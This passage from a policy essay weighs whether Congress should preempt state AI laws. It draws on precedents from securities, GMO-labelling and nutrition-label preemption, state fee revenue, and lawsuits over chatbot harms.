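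The faster cases also involved subjects that Congress understood better. By the time Vermont's law on genetically modified food took effect, most experts agreed that the food posed no additional risk, so Congress could judge that a weaker federal label would do little harm. Experts have no comparable agreement about what the next generation of AI models will be able to do or which precautions work. What legislators have learned matters more than how much time has passed, and they have had less than a year to see California's frontier law in force.

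Waiting also has risks. Frazier worries that early state rules will favor large companies, which can afford to comply, and keep out new ones that might have built something better. He also thinks legislatures rarely repeal bad laws, so an experiment becomes permanent unless it has an expiry date. Bullock partly agrees, conceding that early regulation can lock an industry into a poor path and that leaving states free may let some misguided laws take effect.

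The evidence so far favors waiting to preempt. In November 2025, Bullock judged that the state AI laws then in force put no significant burden on developers or deployers. Colorado's original law worried companies most, and the state replaced it before it took effect. President Obama signed the federal replacement for Vermont's law less than a month after that law took effect, which suggests that Congress can act quickly against a state law that seriously disrupts a national industry.

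Waiting to write *federal* safety rules, by contrast, could do much more harm. According to IFP, the government was largely unprepared for the jump in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos model. Weeks after its release, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to it. But Congress could require developers to share models and report incidents without displacing any state law, as it did when it began regulating securities in 1933.

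Preempting state laws before writing federal rules would be the worst order. Bullock recalls that most of the moratorium's supporters said they would write federal rules later. But once states had lost their powers, Congress would have had less reason to strike a deal, and nobody could have learned from weaknesses in state laws, such as the vague safety plans that California's law permits.

### A settled law of fraud

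State securities fraud laws differed in 1996, and New York's did not require proof of intent. But regulators, companies and judges had for decades applied versions of the same basic rule, that a seller may not deceive a buyer about something important to the purchase. Congress therefore had a fairly good idea of what it was preserving when it left state fraud enforcement in place.

State laws against deceptive business practices already cover lies about AI in much the same way. For harms that involve no deception, the nearest equivalents are negligence, product liability and discrimination law, and courts are still working out how these apply to AI.

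Just Security points to negligence and product liability lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly contributed to suicides or violence. The companies reply that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, and that they owe no duty of care to users who turn to it for therapy. Just Security accuses the industry of telling legislatures that existing law is good enough for AI, then arguing in court that it does not apply.

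That is a fair criticism of any company that has made both arguments. It does not show that general law will fail, because courts may reject the companies' defenses. Judges applied negligence law to trains and cars without waiting for a statute on each, and they may do the same with chatbots. If they accept the defenses instead, a state legislature would normally amend its law to cover chatbots. But if Congress had saved only "generally applicable" law, that amendment might be preempted.

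The phrase is hard to apply even where the underlying rule is old. Just Security notes that some states require employers to audit their automated hiring tools for bias. The ban on discrimination applies to every employer, but the audit requirement applies only to certain software, so a court could classify such a law either way.

State securities regulators, who had direct experience of federal preemption, made a similar objection in 2025. In a 16 May letter to congressional leaders, NASAA (2025) argued that the proposed ten-year moratorium broke a Senate rule against putting unrelated policy in budget bills and would expose the public to more AI-powered scams. It wrote again in June, and in a December letter it applauded lawmakers for leaving a ban out of the annual defense bill (NASAA, 2025).

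The moratorium had an exception for general law, so states could probably still have prosecuted most AI washing. But NASAA said that none of the exceptions resolved its concerns. It was worried about rules states had not yet written, and cautioned Congress not to assume that state securities laws could deal with AI unchanged.

Oregon is the main regulator of the hypothetical Portland adviser while it manages $60 million. Suppose the adviser lets a chatbot recommend investments, and Oregon requires a licensed person to check each recommendation. The moratorium would probably have blocked that rule unless Oregon applied it equally to comparable tools without AI. A broad ban on state AI laws could therefore have stopped states from updating the rules for firms that Congress had told them to supervise.

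NASAA's evidence on fraud is weaker than this argument. It cites $50.5 billion in losses to online scams over five years, but that total is not limited to scams that used AI. Its members reported a "steady" number of cases involving the misuse of AI in each of three years, which does not suggest rapid growth. State regulators also have an interest in keeping their authority. Still, the text of the moratorium supports their complaint about frozen rules, which does not depend on the fraud figures.

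### Revenue and work for the states

The 1996 act let states keep fees worth more than $200 million a year, along with authority over licensing, small offerings, small advisers and fraud cases. States do not collect large fees from AI model developers, so they have no similar revenue to protect. The moratorium would have made such revenue hard to create, because it allowed states to charge fees on AI systems only if the fees were reasonable, based on cost, and no heavier than those on comparable technology. Texas's securities fees could not have met that standard because they far exceed what its regulator spends.

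Congress could create its own fee and share the revenue with the states, but far fewer companies would pay it than pay securities fees. If the 5,500 mutual funds of 1996 had paid all of the fees that the House bill preserved, they would have paid an average of around $40,000 each. To raise the same amount, each of the six developers in the White House accord would have to pay $35 million to $40 million. The largest companies could probably afford that, but they might reasonably ask what the states were doing in return.

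States would keep much of their regulatory role under a narrow bill. Most of their AI laws concern uses such as hiring, health care, political advertising and policing, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have preempted almost none of those. Only California, New York and Illinois would have lost frontier safety laws they had already passed, though the other states would have lost the option of passing one. On this view, states would give up too little to need much compensation.

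The March 2026 White House framework would have ended state regulation of AI development altogether, without a federal regulator to take over the work. According to Just Security, the only new duties it proposed for developers concerned child safety. The framework had no provisions on discrimination in hiring or lending, and it did not require developers to test frontier models before release.

The Senate version of the 2025 moratorium would have attached a new condition to federal broadband funds, whereas in 1996 states kept income they already had.

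Congress gave states better terms when it preempted their rules on nutrition labels. State leaders worried that federal rules would be weak and enforcement distant, and the first Bush administration doubted that preemption was necessary. Congress then wrote strict rules and let states enforce them but not change them. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that this compromise won the administration's support, and they find that such compromises are most likely when companies fear a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule.

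Parts of the AI industry may now be in that position. OpenAI has asked for federal safety duties, and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, also called for them after the November election (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). State attorneys general might accept the right to enforce a strict federal standard, especially if Congress also paid for investigators with the technical skill to enforce it. California, New York and Illinois would have the least reason to accept a weak standard, because they already have their own to enforce.
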